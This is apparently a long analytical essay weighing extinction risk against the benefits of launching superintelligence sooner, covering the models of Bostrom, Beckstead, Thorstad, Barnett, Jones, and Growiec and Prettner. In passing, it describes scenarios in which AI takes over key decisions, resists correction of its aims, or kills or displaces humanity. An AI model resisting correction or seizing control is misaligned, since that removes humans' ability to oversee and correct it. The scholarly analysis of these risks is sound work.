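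One possible defence is that the 2.5% includes other dangers, such as nuclear war or engineered diseases. These would have to add 1.7 percentage points a year. That means about a 50% chance that something other than AI kills everyone within 40 years, and Bostrom doesn't claim anything like that.

He does consider how technology could change the death rate. Waiting would become more deadly if AI systems just short of superintelligence made war or biological attacks more likely, and much less deadly if doctors learned to slow ageing. In his example, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. Fewer people would then die during a 50-year wait than would die during a ten-year wait now, and most people could expect to live to see a very safe launch. He thinks the more dangerous world is more likely in the short term, because new medicines take years to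 test and distribute.

Bostrom wrote in the paper that it is "clear" that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon. In the version he posted to a forum, he wrote "plausible" instead. "Plausible" is the better word because the answer depends so much on the death rate.

### Does 1,400 years matter?

Some readers thought that the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary. One claimed that a million years would have made the model recommend an immediate launch in all but extreme cases. The formula doesn't bear this out. The table uses Bostrom's death rate of 2.5%, a launch risk that starts at 50%, and 10% progress:

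| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Break-even risk, now or never | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 43 years (cancer cured) | 7% | 34 years |
| 60 years | 33% | 19.5 years |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 9.4 years |
| 1,000,000 years | Almost 100% | 9.1 years |

Raising the assumed life expectancy after a successful launch from 1,400 years to a million shortens the optimal wait by less than four months, because people would also have more to lose if the launch failed. Lowering the assumed benefit changes the wait much more. If superintelligence could treat diseases but not ageing, people should wait decades for a safer launch. The case for a short wait therefore depends on radical life extension, or at least on a much better quality of life, and the evidence from cancer drugs has little bearing on either.

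The benefits might also reach only some people, though Bostrom assumes that everyone benefits. If one person in ten got 1,400 years and the rest kept their 40, the average would be 176 years and the break-even risk would fall to 77%.

### "Exactly the same people"

Yudkowsky and Soares say that superintelligence would kill the same people as delay, which in effect puts the risk of launching close to 100%. At that level of risk, Bostrom's formula largely supports their opposition to launching now. With a 99% risk, the best choice under the formula is never to launch if safety doesn't improve, and to wait about 16 years if safety improves by 10% a year.

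In response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom says that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. This is true, but it is a better reply to a permanent ban than to their actual position, which allows for building superintelligence eventually, as Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote. His timing model is a more useful reply because it compares possible launch dates.

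Bostrom disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about more than how dangerous a launch would be. Suppose the risk starts at 99% and falls by 0.1% a year. By Bostrom's formula, it would be best to wait 58 years and then launch at a risk of 93%, because a 7% chance of 1,400 years is worth more than the 40 years people would otherwise have. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably refuse to launch at that risk however long people had waited. They call it madness to go ahead with a launch while accepting that it would probably kill everyone.

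Bostrom also points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everybody. His formulas use the chance of death as the launch risk, which could be lower than the chance of misalignment. This weakens the claim that the same people would die, although surviving under a hostile superintelligence might not be much benefit.

### Killing 97% to save 3%

Another of Bostrom's footnotes allows launch risk to mean the expected fraction of the population that dies. A forum commenter concluded that, on this reading, a 97% chance of killing everyone is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. He thought nearly everyone would find the second option horrible. He added that the first is even worse for anyone who cares at all about future generations, because in the second the surviving 3% could have descendants.

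Bostrom replied that he never meant the 97% figure as an acceptable level of risk. It shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and his later models include other considerations. He also thought that killing a random part of the population might be morally different from allowing technology to continue, even if the numbers were the same. The second deal also leaves the survivors and the dead with very unequal lives, which some people consider bad in itself.

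The commenter answered that the later models have the same problem with lower numbers. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under the basic timing model is when the risk reaches 32%, which gives a life expectancy of 774 years. He thought it would be better to wait a few decades until the risk was close to zero. On Bostrom's assumptions, waiting until the risk was 5% would take 45 years and reduce life expectancy to about 460 years, because two-thirds of the people now alive would die first. With a realistic death rate, far fewer would die in the early decades, so waiting would reduce life expectancy much less.

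The commenter is right that the two deals are equal in the basic model, which adds up expected years of life regardless of how people lose them. But this doesn't show that every risk of death is as bad as killing the corresponding number of people. Doctors perform operations that kill one patient in a hundred, but nobody thinks this means they may kill one patient to cure 99 others. Bostrom's distinction between killing people and allowing technology to continue is less convincing when applied to the company that launches the system, because a company that knowingly takes a 32% risk with everyone's life is doing more than allowing technology to continue.

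### Has the model assumed the hard problems away?

Other commenters objected to what the model counts. One said people want things that years of healthy life don't capture, such as happy lives for their children, a world that continues after them, and a world they can understand. He thought the calculation left out nearly all the moral and practical problems, and he expected others to use it as a general argument for speed. Another said the conclusion was built into the assumptions, because almost any gamble looks worthwhile if only the lives of present people count and only AI can extend those lives by centuries.

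Bostrom agreed that the person-affecting view might be wrong and said he wouldn't endorse it all things considered. He thought it could still be part of a more complex view, and that philosophers often work out what follows from a single position. He granted that concern for children favours a later launch, but said concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one. AI might also help people understand the world better. He accepted that others might quote the paper out of context. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom criticises the restriction to existing people as a "deniability clause".

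The charge that the conclusion was built into the assumptions is fair for the choice between now and never, where the gap between 1,400 years and 40 almost entirely determines the answer. It is less fair for the timing model, which often recommends waiting for years and gives the longest waits at middling rates of progress. Neither result is obvious from the assumptions. But people alive today commonly want humanity to continue, and a model of what is best for them ought to include that preference. *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, lists the omission of this preference as one of the paper's two biggest weaknesses.

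The other weakness in that summary is that Bostrom ignores outcomes worse than extinction, such as a permanent victory for one's worst political enemies. In his models, the worst result of a launch is death, which counts as zero further years. If a launch could lead to 1,400 years of life as bad as the years after a successful launch would be good, each percentage point of that risk would cancel a percentage point of the chance of success. This risk could matter even if it were much smaller than the risk of extinction.

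### Would the date ever arrive?

Another objection is that the launch date might keep being pushed back. If the best wait in the model is three years, the population a year later will still have 40 years left on average, and running the model again might give three years again.

In the basic model this doesn't happen, because the launch risk has fallen in the meantime. Starting from a 50% risk with 10% progress, the recommended wait is 9.4 years today and 8.4 years a year from now. With realistic death rates the date could slip somewhat, because a later calculation for everyone then alive would include people born during the wait, who would have reason to wait longer than the ageing people who made the first calculation. The launch would not be postponed forever, as long as safety kept improving.

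Bostrom worries more that people would postpone the launch forever for reasons outside the formula. They might keep putting it off, like a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps deciding to do it in a minute. Or the people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, since by then a new group of healthy people may have replaced them. He thinks that competition would probably prevent this, but that a single dominant developer or an international body that controlled the date could delay indefinitely.

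## Why future generations can justify a long delay

Bostrom's 2026 models count only people who are already alive. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that if everyone who might ever live also counts, a small gain in safety can justify a delay far longer than any human life.

### Lives lost every second

Bostrom starts with the roughly 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. Nearly all their energy goes to waste. If an advanced civilization could support ten billion people around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. If each of them lived for a century, every century's delay in settling it would forgo 10²³ lives, or more than ten trillion per second of delay.

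His higher estimate assumes that computers could run human minds. He cites estimates that the energy of one star could power 10⁴² operations a second and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. Each star could then support 10²⁵ minds, and each second of delay would mean about 10²⁹ fewer lives.

Nobody has built any of this technology, and simulated minds might not be conscious. Bostrom says the exact figures don't matter as long as they are huge. For comparison, about two people die each second from all causes. So if possible future people count fully, the deaths in the "cure for cancer" argument are a tiny part of the loss from delay.

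This looks like an overwhelming case for haste, because settling space one second sooner would do more good than almost any charity. The argument assumes that creating a worthwhile life is good, and that such a life counts in full no matter how many others there are or how late it comes.

### Why safety outweighs speed

Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, because a delay loses only a small part of the future while extinction loses all of it. If the settled future lasted a billion years, each equally good, a one-year delay would lose a billionth of its value. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would gain a hundredth of that value, as much as a delay of ten million years would lose. Bostrom says "over" ten million years because galaxies last for billions of years.

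Utilitarians, who want as much total well-being as possible, can therefore simplify their goal to "Minimize existential risk!" Speed matters to them only if it has no effect on safety. The calculation assumes that the future ends on a fixed date. If a later start meant a later end, as in one of Ord's cases, the delay would not shorten the settled future.

In his talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) called this maxim a rule of thumb and applied it to AI. He wanted AI to arrive a little later than it otherwise would, to leave more time to prepare. But he said that if some other technology were about to wipe out humanity, it might be better to gamble on AI as soon as possible. Counting future generations favours the course that makes extinction least likely, which is usually but not always the slower one.

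### Arriving sooner or ending up somewhere better

In his doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), the philosopher Nick Beckstead distinguishes speeding up development from changing where it leads. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so a little later, and the world today would be much the same. The American constitution could easily have been different, and people would still be living with the difference. Beckstead calls a lasting difference of this kind a trajectory change. *Past and future trajectory changes* specifies that an event doesn't qualify if it would have happened anyway a bit later.

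If AI found a cure for cancer in 2040 and ordinary research would have found it in 2060, patients in those 20 years would gain enormously, but people in 2200 would have the cure either way. Human extinction in 2040, by contrast, would still matter in 2200 and in every later century.

Beckstead gives humanity at least a 1% chance of surviving for a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1% chance of surviving for 100 trillion years. That makes its expected future ten billion years long. Cutting extinction risk by one in a million would then add 10,000 expected years, whereas he thinks people could realistically speed up progress by a few decades at best.

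He also thinks Bostrom's maxim is too narrow. Better values or political institutions might make the whole future a thousandth better without preventing any catastrophe, which would be worth as much as cutting extinction risk by a tenth of a percentage point. So who controls superintelligence, and under what rules, may matter as much as when it is launched.

Faster development can itself change the trajectory. In one rough example, Beckstead supposes that getting through the next century a year faster would slightly reduce the chance of a nuclear war that kills everyone. He multiplies four probabilities of 1% to get a reduction of one in 100 million, which is worth 100 expected years, compared with one for the year saved. He accepts that others might estimate that speed raises the risk, but thinks the effects are unlikely to cancel out. Whether later generations would benefit from an earlier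 superintelligence therefore depends almost entirely on how the earlier date affects the risk of extinction.

### The exchange rate between risk and delay

The disagreement between these views comes down to one number, the extra extinction risk that is worth accepting to launch a year sooner.

If only existing people count, the number is at most about 0.7%. Each year 0.76% of them die, and Bostrom's stopping rule subtracts 0.07 percentage points for a year of ordinary life. This is a maximum because it assumes that superintelligence would stop ageing and that the launch would otherwise be perfectly safe.

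If everyone who might ever live counts and the future lasts a billion years, getting advanced AI a year sooner justifies a risk of at most about one in a billion. Someone who counts only existing people could accept roughly seven million times as much risk for the same gain.

Most people's views probably lie somewhere in between. One forum commenter, who described himself as mostly concerned with the long-term future, suggested accepting a year of delay if it reduced existential risk by at least 0.1%. He chose that figure to allow for a war or pandemic during the wait, after which people might develop AI under worse conditions. If deaths were the only harm from delay, he would lower the threshold to 0.002%. He guessed that common-sense morality was also closer to 0.1% than to 1%, because people care more about their children having a future than about defeating old age.

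Another participant replied that it would be extremely surprising if any government chose a 0.1% risk of extinction to get advanced AI a year earlier, and thought society would endorse something closer to 0.01%. A 0.1% risk amounts to 8.2 million expected deaths among people alive today. The commenter answered that governments don't yet take advanced AI seriously, and that they already tolerate large nuclear risks they could reduce. This is a fair answer, although tolerating an existing danger is easier than accepting a new one.

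Societies spend far more on medicine than on preventing extinction, which a participant in the same discussion took as a sign that the common-sense rate is nearer 1%. But societies also spend very little on research into ageing, so by the same reasoning they don't care much about the deaths that superintelligence is supposed to prevent.

The table converts each rate into the longest delay worth accepting to cut extinction risk by one percentage point:

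| View | Extra risk accepted per year sooner | Delay worth one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| Only existing people count | 0.7% | About 17 months |
| Mixed view, including other dangers | 0.1% | 10 years |
| Guess at what society would endorse | 0.01% | 100 years |
| Mixed view, deaths only | 0.002% | 500 years |
| Everyone who might live counts | One in a billion | 10 million years |

The delays of a century or more come only from simple multiplication. After that long, almost nobody alive today would be left to save, so someone with a mixed view would have even less reason to hurry.

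People who disagree about how much future generations count may still agree about a particular pause. The commenter thought a well-timed pause of about five years could halve the risk. If the risk were 10%, the pause would remove five percentage points, and someone who counts only existing people would accept it for a reduction of about three and a half points. If the pause removed only a tenth of a point, that person would reject it, but someone who gives future generations full weight would still accept it. So the choice between the two views matters most when waiting makes AI only slightly safer.

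### People who may never exist

The rate of one in a billion depends on the view that it is a loss when happy people never come to exist. Many people don't accept this view, because someone who never exists can't miss being alive.

In 2003, Bostrom considered the view that only existing people count. On this view, each of them would lose about 40 years of life on average if humanity went extinct, which he thought put extinction in the same range as poverty and disease. If they might live long enough to enjoy the future after space is settled, they would need the technology soon enough to survive until then. People who hold this view therefore have to balance speed against safety, which Bostrom tries to do with his 2026 models.

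Beckstead points out that a strict person-affecting view gives no reason to prefer a future of excellent lives to a future of lives barely worth living. Any large decision changes which couples meet and when they conceive, so it affects who will be alive in 2200. None of those people can be worse off because of the decision, since they would not have existed without it.

A milder view gives future people less weight than existing ones. This avoids the problem but hardly changes the conclusion. If each future person counted for a thousandth as much as a living one, the 10²³ people in Bostrom's lower estimate would still outweigh the eight billion alive today by more than ten billion to one.

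*A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste* relies less on the value of creating people. It argues that if humanity survives, how well things go matters in proportion to how many people will live with the result. This is a good reason to prevent a permanent tyranny but a weaker reason to prevent extinction, because extinction would leave nobody to live badly.

Time discounting would change the result much more. If each year of the settled future counted for 1% less than the year before, delaying that future by a year would reduce its value by about 1%, however long the future lasted. The exchange rate would then be about 1%, which is higher than the rate for existing people alone.

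Beckstead, like most philosophers, rejects this kind of discounting. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit, in which someone buries broken glass in a forest and a child later steps on it. At a discount rate of 5% a year, an injury 110 years from now would count for less than a hundredth as much as the same injury ten years from now, although the child would suffer just as much. Some economists reply that without discounting, people today would have to make enormous sacrifices for later generations. Beckstead thinks this shows that there are limits to what morality can demand, but he still holds that the later injury is just as bad.

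### Small chances of a vast future

Suppose a year's delay would reduce extinction risk by one in 100 million but lead to 62 million deaths, the number that now occur each year. That reduction would save an expected 82 people among those alive today. If a reduction of one in a billion is just enough to justify a year's delay, the benefit of this delay would still be ten times the harm.

Few people would accept that trade, and their reluctance seems reasonable. Beckstead discusses an extreme version of the problem, which he calls fanaticism. On this view, any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, is better than any chance of a finitely good one. He found that rejecting fanaticism conflicts with other principles that seem obvious, and he admits he has no solution.

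People who want to delay superintelligence usually don't rely on such tiny probabilities. They tend to think the risk is at least several per cent and that waiting would remove a good part of it. The objection is much stronger against anyone who would impose a year's deaths for a reduction in risk too small to measure.

It may not even be possible to tell whether effects that small are good or bad. In his 2014 talk, Bostrom imagined a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list to save everyone time. He thought this might make the world worse in expectation, because its main effect might be to speed up AI. He recommended changing plans less than a new argument of this kind seems to require. He also suggested weighting each moral theory by how likely it is to be true. A person who did this would probably settle on a rate between one in a billion and 0.7%.

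### How long the future would last

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the utilitarian assumptions for the sake of argument but disputes the arithmetic. He argues that a future of a billion years is likely only if the risk of extinction is extremely low, whereas many people who want to reduce that risk think it is high.

In the simplest model in *High risk, low reward*, every century is equally valuable and carries the same extinction risk, r. The expected future is then (1 − r)/r centuries, or only four centuries if the risk is 20% per century. Eliminating the risk for this century alone would add just one century, because the risk would return in the next.

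The same problem affects claims about tiny reductions in risk. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) examines Bostrom's later claim that cutting extinction risk by one in 100 million would be worth at least 100 million lives. The claim assumes that the cut raises humanity's chance of lasting a billion years by the same amount. But to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to keep the risk below about two in a million per century. That is around 100,000 times lower than the 15 to 20% that many people estimate for this century.

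Thorstad accepts that the future could be vast if the risk is high now but soon falls and stays low. He calls this the time of perils hypothesis and doubts that the evidence supports it. The table uses his model to show how much the exchange rate depends on that hypothesis. The last column is one year divided by the expected future.

| Extinction risk per century | Expected future | Extra risk accepted per year sooner |
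|---|---|---|
| 20% in every century | 400 years | 0.25% |
| 20% this century, then 1% | 8,000 years | 0.0125% |
| 20% this century, then one in a million | 80 million years | About one in 80 million |

If the risk stays at 20%, counting future generations lowers the acceptable risk only to about a third of what it would be if only existing people counted. A constant increase in value from each century to the next would help, but not enough. Thorstad calculates that, with such an increase, removing a tenth of this century's risk would still be worth only half as much as the present century.

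This is a serious objection to the claim that risk is high but the future is almost certain to be long. It is less damaging to someone who is unsure whether the future will be long. If there is even a 1% chance, which is small but not absurdly so, that risk falls to one in a million per century after this one, the expected future is still about 800,000 years, and the acceptable risk for each year sooner is about one in 800,000.

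One reason to expect such a fall is that aligned superintelligence might protect humanity. Settling other stars would also help, since no single catastrophe could then easily kill everyone. Someone who wants to delay superintelligence for the sake of a vast future may therefore be relying on superintelligence to make that future possible. This is not a contradiction, but it makes a permanent ban harder to defend on these grounds than a delay.

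### AI successors

Matthew Barnett, who favours speeding up AI, questions whether human extinction caused by AI would leave the future empty. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would leave no one to build a civilization, but an AI that killed or displaced humanity might build its own. If the members of that civilization were conscious and lived well, a utilitarian would have to count their lives too.

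Barnett argues that the usual case for delay depends on a preference for the human species that is not strictly utilitarian. He compares replacement by AI to one generation dying and the next taking over. He still thinks human extinction would be terrible for the people alive when it happened. But if the far future would be about as good whether humans or AIs inhabit it, the choice depends on what is best for people alive today, and he thinks they should favour speed unless the risk is high.

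He acknowledges that someone could give a utilitarian argument for delay, for example by showing that AI systems would not be conscious or would create a great deal of suffering, but he complains that people who want to delay AI rarely do. The demand for such an argument is fair, and Beckstead would accept part of it, since he uses "humanity" to include any valuable successors. By that definition, an AI takeover would be an existential catastrophe only if the AI did much less with the future than people would have done.

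Some of Barnett's critics reply that they value human civilization for its own sake. This is a good reason for someone who isn't a utilitarian, and most people aren't. Others say that he has given no evidence that an AI civilization would be as valuable as a human one. Barnett answers that it could also be more valuable, because AI systems might turn out to have better values than people. He thinks delaying by default is no more reasonable than accelerating by default, and that a delay might entrench human values that are worse.

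But we can set the far future aside only if the two civilizations are almost exactly equal in expected value. If both would last a billion years and the AI civilization were only 1% worse, replacing humanity would lose as much value as a delay of ten million years. The acceptable risk for each year of delay avoided would then be one in ten million, still far below 0.7%.

There is also some reason to expect a difference of more than 1%. People are conscious and often care about other conscious beings, whereas a misaligned system could have aims that involve no conscious beings. It might fill the galaxy with machines that feel nothing. An aligned system could help people create digital minds that live well, if that turned out to be possible and good.

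## Economic models of growth and extinction risk

The main benefit in Bostrom's 2026 models is longer life. Economists have mostly started with income instead, because AI that did research could make people far richer, and economics already has methods for weighing money against the risk of death. In their models, the acceptable chance of extinction ranges from less than one in 300 to one in three.

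### How long to run a dangerous AI

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a planner who wants the highest expected well-being and has to decide how many years to run an AI. A journal published the paper a year later as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). Each year of running the AI raises consumption (what people spend on goods and services) by 10%, compared with the 2% a year that Americans are used to. Each year also carries the same risk of killing everyone. After T years:

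- Consumption per person is c = c₀ × e^(gT), where c₀ is consumption today and g is 10%.
- The chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly extinction risk.

The planner then switches the AI off, and the survivors keep that level of consumption forever. To simplify the mathematics, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, so T in effect measures how far the planner pushes the AI.

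The well-being that a person gets from a year of life is:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or ū + ln c if γ = 1

Here γ measures how fast marginal utility diminishes, and ū is a constant that makes life better than death, which has a well-being of zero. If γ is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is above 1, well-being can never exceed ū. Jones sets average American consumption today at 1, and with γ = 2 the formula becomes 7 − 1/c. An average American then has a well-being of 6, and no increase in consumption could raise it above 7.

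To decide when to stop, the planner needs to know what a year of life is worth in money. American policymakers value a 40-year-old's life at about $10 million. Spread over 40 remaining years, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption of $40,000. Jones calls this multiple v(c), which equals u(c) / (u′(c) × c), where u′(c) is the extra well-being from one more unit of consumption. The planner should keep the AI running as long as:

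δ × v(c) ≤ g

The left side is the yearly risk of losing everyone's life, multiplied by what life is worth. The right side is the growth from running the AI for another year. If the yearly risk is 1%, the cost today is 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption, and the gain is 10%, so the planner goes ahead. But people value their lives more as they get richer, and the planner stops when a year of life is worth ten times consumption. How soon that happens depends on γ:

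| γ | Years of running the AI | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the cost is 12% of consumption from the start, and the planner never turns the AI on, whatever γ is. Jones says he made up both risk levels for illustration. Since nobody can tell a yearly risk of 1% from one of 2%, the result for log utility gives little practical guidance.

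The same rule implies that poor people should accept more risk from AI than rich people. With γ = 2, a person who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 times their consumption, so they would accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for 10% growth. Someone who consumes twice the average would accept less than 0.8%.

### Why longer life justifies more risk than income does

Suppose AI delivers its benefit immediately or kills everyone immediately, and that nothing would change without it. A launch is worthwhile if (1 − launch risk) × well-being after a successful launch is greater than well-being today. The table uses Jones's value of 6 for today's well-being, ignores discounting, and shows the highest risk worth accepting:

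| What AI delivers | Log utility | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the income | 10% | 8% |
| Ten times the income | 28% | 13% |
| A thousand times the income | 54% | 14% |
| Twice as many years of life, same income | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times as many years of life, same income | 90% | 90% |

With γ = 2, going from ten times today's income to a thousand times adds only about one percentage point. Extra years don't lose their value this way, because each new year is as good as the last. Jones (2025) says in a set of slides that people don't need a fourth flat-screen television but do need more years to enjoy what they have. He adds that it makes no difference whether a person is killed by cancer or by AI, so only the total risk of dying matters.

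Jones's second model works on this principle. It has a single launch with a one-time risk, and without AI consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The planner counts people born later as well, but discounts the future at 1% a year after allowing for births. These are the highest launch risks the planner would accept:

| What AI delivers | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
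| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite income at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite income and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

For γ = 2, infinite income justifies only half the 14% extinction risk in the simpler calculation, because people would have grown richer without AI. Halving the death rate matters far more than any amount of money. Jones's formula gives a cutoff of 26% if AI halves the death rate and does nothing for growth, and adding infinite income raises the cutoff only to 29%.

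This is good support for the "cure for cancer" argument, because it makes health a much better reason to accept risk than wealth. But Jones's model exaggerates the benefit of halving the death rate. He assumes people face the same risk of death at every age, so halving it doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With real death rates, it would add only about eight years. At a 1% discount rate, eight more years would justify a launch risk of about 13.5% for someone with 40 years left, and the three years gained from curing cancer would justify about 6%.

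Jones then lowers the discount rate to give later generations more weight. If AI brings infinite income but no longer lives, the cutoff for γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, much as one would expect from Bostrom's 2003 argument. But if AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff rises from 30% to 91%. With fewer deaths and the same birth rate, the population grows faster forever, and a planner who barely discounts the future gives the extra people enormous weight. In another of Jones's examples, with a fixed number of births, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of 50%.

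Both results assume that people would never live longer without AI. If ordinary medicine would have halved the death rate by 2150 anyway, AI would only make those longer lives come sooner. Beckstead distinguishes arriving sooner from ending up somewhere better, and this would be only the former. A planner who cares about the distant future would accept very little extinction risk for it.

### A planner who refuses 0.3%

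Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much stricter result. Their title refers to the informal name for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, which they divide into four parts. Transformative AI, able to do every economically valuable task better than people, may arrive (p₁) and take over the most important decisions (p₂). It may then be misaligned from the start (p₃), or it may begin well aligned but resist correction when its aims later turn out to be wrong (p₄). The total is:

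p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If each part has a probability of 50%, the total probability is about 19%. In this model, growth explodes only if AI takes over, because human decision-makers would slow everything down. Growiec and Prettner expect consumption to grow by 30% a year after a takeover and by 1.75% a year without one.

In the paper's main case, γ is 1.5 and the planner discounts the future at 3% a year. The planner would accept a one-off extinction risk only if it was below 0.28%. One sentence in the paper gives 0.0028%, but the table and the discussion both give 0.28%. If extinction were certain but delayed, the planner would go ahead only if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. If the risk kept rising as people got richer, the planner would never go ahead.

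These results depend heavily on γ. With log utility (γ = 1), the planner would accept a one-off risk of up to 45%, compared with 0.28% at γ = 1.5. With γ = 2 the limit is about 0.001%, and with γ = 0.7 the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Growiec and Prettner choose 1.5 because studies of how people save and work support a value near it.

But γ explains only part of the strictness, since Jones's planner has a higher γ and accepts a 4.9% risk. The other reason is how well off people already are. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of a subsistence level, at which life is no better than death. Their results imply that average consumption today is about 47,000 times that level. For someone who spends $47,000 a year, subsistence would be one dollar a year. With γ = 1.5, such a person already has 99.5% of the well-being that infinite wealth could bring,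 so the extra wealth from AI could add very little.

The same assumption makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, or $20 million, 80 times Jones's figure. Nobody behaves as if a year of life were worth anything like that much. If subsistence were a sixteenth of today's consumption, or about $2,900 a year in the example, a year of life would be worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's model. With everything else unchanged, the planner would then accept a risk of up to about 16%. So the 0.28% limit is weak evidence that people should refuse small risks from AI.

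Growiec and Prettner also leave out individual deaths, so in their model AI makes people rich without making them live longer. They acknowledge that cures would make the gamble more attractive, but they expect AI to bring far more extinction risk than it could remove from other sources, such as pandemics and asteroids. They may be right, but the case for cures is mostly about ordinary deaths, which this comparison doesn't include.

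### How much to spend on safety

Unlike delay, spending money to make AI safer doesn't make patients wait longer for cures. Growiec and Prettner estimate how much consumption their planner would give up, every year forever, to remove the risk of extinction. They use log utility here, which makes the planner more tolerant of risk and lowers the estimates. To remove a 1% risk of immediate extinction and a further 1% risk 50 years later, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption, and about 25% with the growth and discount rates of the main case. For a 10% immediate risk, the figure is 87.5%.

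These estimates are more reliable than the 0.28% limit because, with log utility, a year of life is worth about 11 years of consumption, much closer to Jones's six. At Jones's value, the lowest estimate for the two 1% risks would still be about 7.5%. But these estimates are the most that perfect safety could be worth, and nobody knows how to achieve it.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, allows for spending that only partly reduces the risk. He begins with COVID, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a death risk of roughly 0.3%. He concedes there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

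His model has one extinction risk that arrives in ten years. The planner spends on safety until another dollar would do as much good if people consumed it. In the baseline case the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that half. The planner cares only about people alive today. These are the best shares of GDP to spend each year:

| What changes | Best share of GDP |
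|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| A future generation as large as today's population counts too | 29.5% |

Jones also tried ten million random combinations of these inputs, with risks between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the combinations it was best to spend nothing, usually because the risk was small and the spending ineffective, but in 65% it was best to spend at least 1% of GDP. With risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

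These shares are too high by Jones's own estimates, at least in the March 2025 draft. He estimates that eliminating all the removable risk in the baseline case would be worth 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost 158% of one year's GDP and remove only two-thirds of that risk. The mismatch seems to arise because his equations measure income in ten-year blocks but the value of life in single years of consumption.

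With both in the same units, the best amount to spend in the baseline case is nothing. Spending 15.8% would then be right if the risk were 10% instead of 1%, and spending 8.3% would be right if it were 5%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, although the survey didn't limit this to the next ten years. So very high spending is defensible only for people who think the risk is about as high as these researchers do.

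Actual spending has been much smaller. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate of about $50 million for work on catastrophic AI risks in 2020, whereas 0.1% of American GDP would be nearly $30 billion.

### How 97% becomes 0.28%

In Bostrom's simplest model, launch risks of up to 97% are acceptable, while the planner in Growiec and Prettner's model rejects a risk of 0.3%. Changing one assumption at a time shows which assumptions cause this gap.

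Discounting future years at 3% lowers Bostrom's limit to 44%. If AI adds no years of life but raises income growth to 30% a year, the highest acceptable risk falls to 16%, assuming that γ is 1.5 and a year of life is worth six years of consumption. This limit is the same whether the planner counts only people alive today or everyone in every later year, because at a 3% discount rate the distant future hardly matters. Raising the value of a year of life from six years of consumption to 430 lowers the acceptable risk to 0.28%.

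The table compares the models. It leaves out Jones's work on spending, which assumes that AI will arrive anyway.

| Model | Who counts | What AI delivers | How fast utility diminishes | Discounting | Can people wait? | Highest risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, now or never | People alive today | 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | Not at all | None | No | 97% |
| Bostrom, basic timing model | People alive today | 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | Not at all | None | Yes | 19% if risk falls by 10% a year |
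| Bostrom's argument of 2003 | Everyone who might ever live | An earlier start to settling space | Not at all | None | Yes | One in a billion per year sooner |
| Jones, income only | People alive now and later | 10% growth | Fast (γ = 2) | 1% a year after births | No | 4.9% |
| Jones, income and health | People alive now and later | 10% growth and 200 years of life instead of 100 | Fast (γ = 2) | 1% a year after births | No | 29% |
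| Growiec and Prettner | The average person in every future year | 30% growth | Fairly fast (γ = 1.5), from a very high starting point | 3% a year | No | 0.28% |

Much of the gap between 97% and 0.28% depends on whether superintelligence would stop ageing or only make people richer. That is a factual question, and evidence about ageing could narrow the gap. How much people would pay for another year of life is also a factual question, and their choices about pay and safety at work support a figure much closer to six years of consumption than to 430.

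Who counts is a question of values, and so is whether a life in 2200 matters less because it is far in the future. Economists can measure how impatient people are about their own futures, but that alone doesn't justify discounting other people's lives at the same rate.

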